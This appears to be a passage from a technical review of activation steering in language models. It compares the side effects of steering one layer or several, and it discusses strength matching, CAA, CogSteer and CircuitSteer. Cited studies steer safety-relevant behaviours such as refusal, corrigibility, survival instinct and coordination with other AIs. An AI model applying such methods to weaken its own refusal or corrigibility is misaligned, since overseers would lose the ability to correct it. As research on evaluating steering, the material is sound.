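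## Does steering fewer layers do less damage?

Steering one layer seems more cautious than steering several. At the same strength per layer, it changes the residual stream less. It also disturbs fewer unrelated computations. A vector added after layer 15 does not affect the first 15 layers, but adding another after layer 5 also changes the input to layers 6 to 15. Steering one layer also requires less tuning. With five possible strengths, a 32-layer model has 160 ways to steer one layer, but 620,000 ways to steer three layers when each layer's strength is chosen separately.

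However, steering a single layer may require a much larger push, and Bajwa and Poesio found that text becomes less coherent as steering strength grows. Steering one layer may also have little effect on a behaviour that many layers write into the residual stream, such as the wrong signs in Phi-4. Later layers may also undo the change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports clearer cases of resistance in Llama-3.3-70B when steering at layer 33 than at layer 50, possibly because more layers remained to correct the disturbance.

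### Why the strength has to match

Many comparisons use the same strength at every steered layer, so steering more layers also means steering harder. Suppose all the vectors point the same way, so that the strengths at the steered layers add up to a total strength. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that each unit of total strength adds 10 points to the target behaviour, and that accuracy on unrelated tests falls by 2 points times the square of the total strength.

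| | Strength per layer | Total strength | Target effect | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Four layers, same strength at each | 1 | 4 | 40 | 32 |
| Four layers, same total strength | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The third row shows that the number of layers steered does not itself affect the damage in this example, even though steering one layer does a sixteenth of the damage when only the first two rows are compared.

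Now suppose that steering one layer is only half as effective, because other layers counteract it. At a total strength of 1, it adds 5 points and still lowers accuracy by 2 points. To add 10 points, it needs a strength of 2, which lowers accuracy by 8 points, four times as much as spreading the change over four layers. Someone who needs a certain effect should therefore compare how much damage each method does when it produces that effect.

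*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) reports that changing neurons in 21 of a model's 36 layers, each of which had helped on validation questions, raised accuracy from 31.56% to 32.92%, while changing them in all 36 lowered it to 29.41%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the other 15 layers were less suitable and, unless the strength per layer was reduced, including them also increased the total strength.

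Matching the total strength is harder when the vectors point in different directions. If K vectors have equal length and an average cosine similarity of c, adding each with strength α shifts the stream by

total shift = α √[K + K(K − 1)c]

in units of one vector's length. Nelwan and Wicaksono found an average similarity of 0.65 between the vectors of the most effective layers in Llama-3-8B. Four such vectors at full strength give a shift of √11.8, or about 3.4, so each would need a strength of about 0.29 to match one layer.

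Nelwan and Wicaksono tested a simpler correction, which divides the strength by √K. They steered the four layers with the largest average individual effects, so the correction halved the strength. They then used GPT-2 Medium to measure the perplexity of the model's explanations of its answers. Higher perplexity means less predictable text, and a large rise usually means the text has broken down. Averaged over six traits in Llama, full strength lowered the probability of the intended answer by 4.0 points and raised perplexity by 142.6. Half strength raised the probability by 10.1 points and perplexity by only 3.2. Most of the damage therefore came from the strength, since the layers stayed the same.

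Almost all the breakdowns involved a single trait in Llama at full strength, which accounted for 915 of the 942 cases in which perplexity rose by more than 100. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. For the other five traits in Llama, stopping early when another layer no longer helped did not improve fluency. Perplexity rose by 2.67 with this adaptive number of layers and by 2.16 with three layers every time.

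### How much damage one layer can do

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) tests how far CAA at a single layer can shift a behaviour before the model loses too much accuracy elsewhere. It covers instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AIs.

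Raj chose the layer only by its effect on the behaviour, then looked for the strength with the largest effect that kept losses within a limit on three protected tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). The limit applied to the lower end of a confidence interval, not just to the measured loss. Raj then tested the same layer and strength on new examples. The setting passed if the behaviour still shifted in the right direction and all three tests stayed within the limit.

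Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions make 56 combinations:

| Largest accepted loss | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that survived on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still shifted the behaviour, so nearly all the failures were on the protected tests. Some of these failures may be due to chance. Suppose steering changes 6% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The lower end of the confidence interval is then more than 1 point below zero, so the setting fails even though accuracy hasn't changed. Picking the strongest setting that just passes also favours settings that scored well by chance on the first set of questions.

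The most effective layers formed a narrow band in each model, but the band's position differed between models. Raj selected layers 11–13 in Llama 2, 12–16 in Llama 3.1 and 13–15 in Mistral, which all have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5, which has 28, the selected layers were 17–19. Layer 13 in Llama corresponds by relative depth to layer 11 in Qwen2.5, six layers before the first one selected there. Azizi and colleagues found a less regular pattern, perhaps because they tested only three layers for each behaviour and model.

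Steering could pass the protected tests and still reduce performance on others. With the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. However, Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and it tended to rise more when the vector was longer relative to the residual stream (ρ = 0.82).

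Open-ended replies had other problems. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the average refusal grade, from 2.62 to 2.51 out of 4, and steering either towards or away from hallucination raised the average hallucination grade from 1.86 to about 2.08. Some of Llama 3.1's steered replies had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

Steering only one layer therefore doesn't guarantee safety. But Raj never steered several layers at once, so we can't tell from the study whether steering more would have done more damage. Raj also chose the layer without considering the protected tests, so another layer might have offered a better compromise.

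### One selected layer against all layers

*CogSteer* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares interventions at one selected layer with interventions at all layers and at the last layer. To select the layer, it searches only the middle third of the model, where activations correlated most strongly with human readers' eye movements, and keeps the layer with the best validation score. It does not use tracing or CAA, and most of its experiments use adapters, which are small trained modules inserted into the model.

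The first comparison covers eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Using all layers gave a higher average test score in GPT-2 Large (77.1, against 75.8 for one layer), but using one layer gave a higher average in Llama 2 7B (80.5 against 78.7) and Mistral 7B (83.2 against 77.3). In Llama, all layers would be slightly ahead without one task, RTE, where they scored 58.2 against 74.7 for one layer. RTE has few training examples, so the adapters in all layers may have overfitted. CAA uses a fixed steering vector with no such training stage, so the advantage of using one layer may not carry over to it.

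For toxicity, steering one layer and steering all layers scored nearly the same. When the aim was to reduce toxicity, the scores were 0.63 with one layer and 0.60 with all layers in GPT-2, 0.59 and 0.62 in Llama, and 0.68 for each in Mistral. Steering the selected layer reduced toxicity more than steering the last layer in GPT-2 and Llama, but slightly less in Mistral.

*CogSteer* did not equalize the strength of the interventions it compared. The adapters in all layers had more than 30 times as many trained parameters as the single adapter, and each version learned its own changes. The quality measures also cover only the intended effects, because GLUE tested the tasks the adapters had learned and the toxicity score doesn't measure fluency. The results show that one well-chosen layer can often achieve the intended effect with far fewer trained parameters, but not that it does less damage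 to other abilities.

### The case for several coordinated layers

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) argue in *CircuitSteer* that steering several layers is safe if the vectors work together. They use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, to find pairs of features in successive autoencoder layers that are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions. They keep the pairs that occur more often with the target behaviour. At each layer, the steering vector is the average direction of the selected features. They steer up to four layers in Gemma-2-2B and five in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

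The baselines include prompting, single-layer CAA, multi-layer CAA and five other methods. The target effect is a reduction in toxicity, anger or sycophancy, and the main quality measure is perplexity relative to the unsteered model. CircuitSteer was the only method with a measurable effect on all four datasets in both models while relative perplexity stayed between 0.01 and 1.5. However, the multi-layer CAA baseline steered the last three layers of each model, where little or no computation remains to act on the added vector.

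A fairer test applies CAA at the same layers as CircuitSteer. The table compares steering one of these layers with steering four:

| Model and method | Toxicity reduction, one layer | Toxicity reduction, four layers | Relative perplexity, one layer | Relative perplexity, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitSteer in Gemma | 0.040 | 0.086 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| CAA in Gemma | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.31 | 6.37 |
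| CircuitSteer in Llama | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| CAA in Llama | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that steering more layers helps only if the vectors are aligned. The results for Gemma fit this, but those for Llama don't. CAA at four layers reduced toxicity as much as CircuitSteer did and kept perplexity much closer to normal. A relative perplexity of 0.10 is also a warning sign, because repetitive text is predictable and so has low perplexity.

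The steering strength was not matched either. Both methods used the same coefficient at every layer, so the total strength grew with each added layer, and if one method's vectors are longer, the same coefficient steers more strongly. In Gemma, CAA reached its full effect with one layer, and adding more layers only raised the perplexity. One would expect this if the steering was too strong, and weaker vectors at four layers might have worked as well as a strong vector at one layer.

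Ablations of CircuitSteer give mixed evidence on whether steering fewer layers does less damage. For sycophancy in Llama, a single-layer version lowered the behaviour by 0.193 with a relative perplexity of 1.04, while the full version lowered it by 0.128 with a relative perplexity of 1.49. For sycophancy in Gemma, only the full version stayed within the perplexity limits.

Saadatinia and colleagues also tested broader abilities under strong steering. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about 3 points in both models, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1.6 points in Gemma and 2.4 in Llama. So steering several layers doesn't have to do much damage. But they didn't run these tests for CAA, so it is unclear whether steering one layer would have done more or less damage.

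### The choice of layers matters more clearly than their number

Steering more layers at a fixed strength per layer can do great damage, but the evidence that the number of layers itself matters is weak. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tuned single-layer and many-layer steering separately. Spreading the vector over many layers made six of the seven models more honest than steering one layer did. The seventh, Mistral 7B, scored 40.7 for honesty with one layer steered and 32.9 with many.

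They also compared ways of spreading the same total steering strength across layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A bell curve over depth worked better than an even spread, a random spread or a block around the best single layer. They measured only honesty, so the gain could have come with losses on other measures.

Nelwan and Wicaksono steered Llama's desire to create allies using two different fixed sets of three layers with the same coefficient, and compared fluency as well as answers. The set chosen by LayerNavigator raised the average probability of the intended answer from 81.2% to 92.0% without any severe loss of fluency. The set with the largest average individual effects lowered it to 80.6% and raised perplexity by about 180. But on questions where the model had been less than 99% sure of the intended answer, the second set did better, raising that answer's probability by 39.1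 points, compared with 25.0 for the LayerNavigator set. It did worse overall because it damaged answers that had already been right. The vectors may differ in length between layers, so part of the gap could still be due to a difference in steering strength.

Raj found another sign that choosing layers only by their effect on the target can be risky. Raj added each behaviour's vector at seven depths, with the same length relative to the residual stream, and measured how much the other six behaviours changed. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the depth and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In the 32-layer models, 42% corresponds to layer 13, which was the chosen layer in 15 of 21 cases. The best layers for changing one behaviour may therefore also be the ones where steering most affects others.

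### Traced layers against random layers

No study covered here measures both the target effects and the side effects of steering layers chosen by causal tracing, compared with steering an equal number of random layers at equal strength. *What's in a Name?*, a study of drug names, includes part of this test, but it compares causally strong layers with a deliberately chosen weak one and measures only the target effect.

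Other comparisons use a different selection method or baseline. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) selects layers without tracing and compares steering them with steering a random half of the layers. TADA, an audio study, selects layers by activation patching but compares steering them with steering all layers.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues came closest to testing this, with a score that also required fluent replies, but they compared attention heads rather than whole layers. Heads chosen by patching did better than random ones. That doesn't show that the same would hold for layers, or that the model's unrelated abilities would suffer less.

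Researchers could test this directly by steering the three layers with the largest tracing effects and, separately, 20 random sets of three layers. They would adjust the steering strength for each set until all reached the same target effect, then compare how much performance drops on several tests not used in the tuning. Half of the random sets should come from the middle of the model. Otherwise, the traced layers could do better just because they avoid the first and last layers, which a practitioner can do without tracing.
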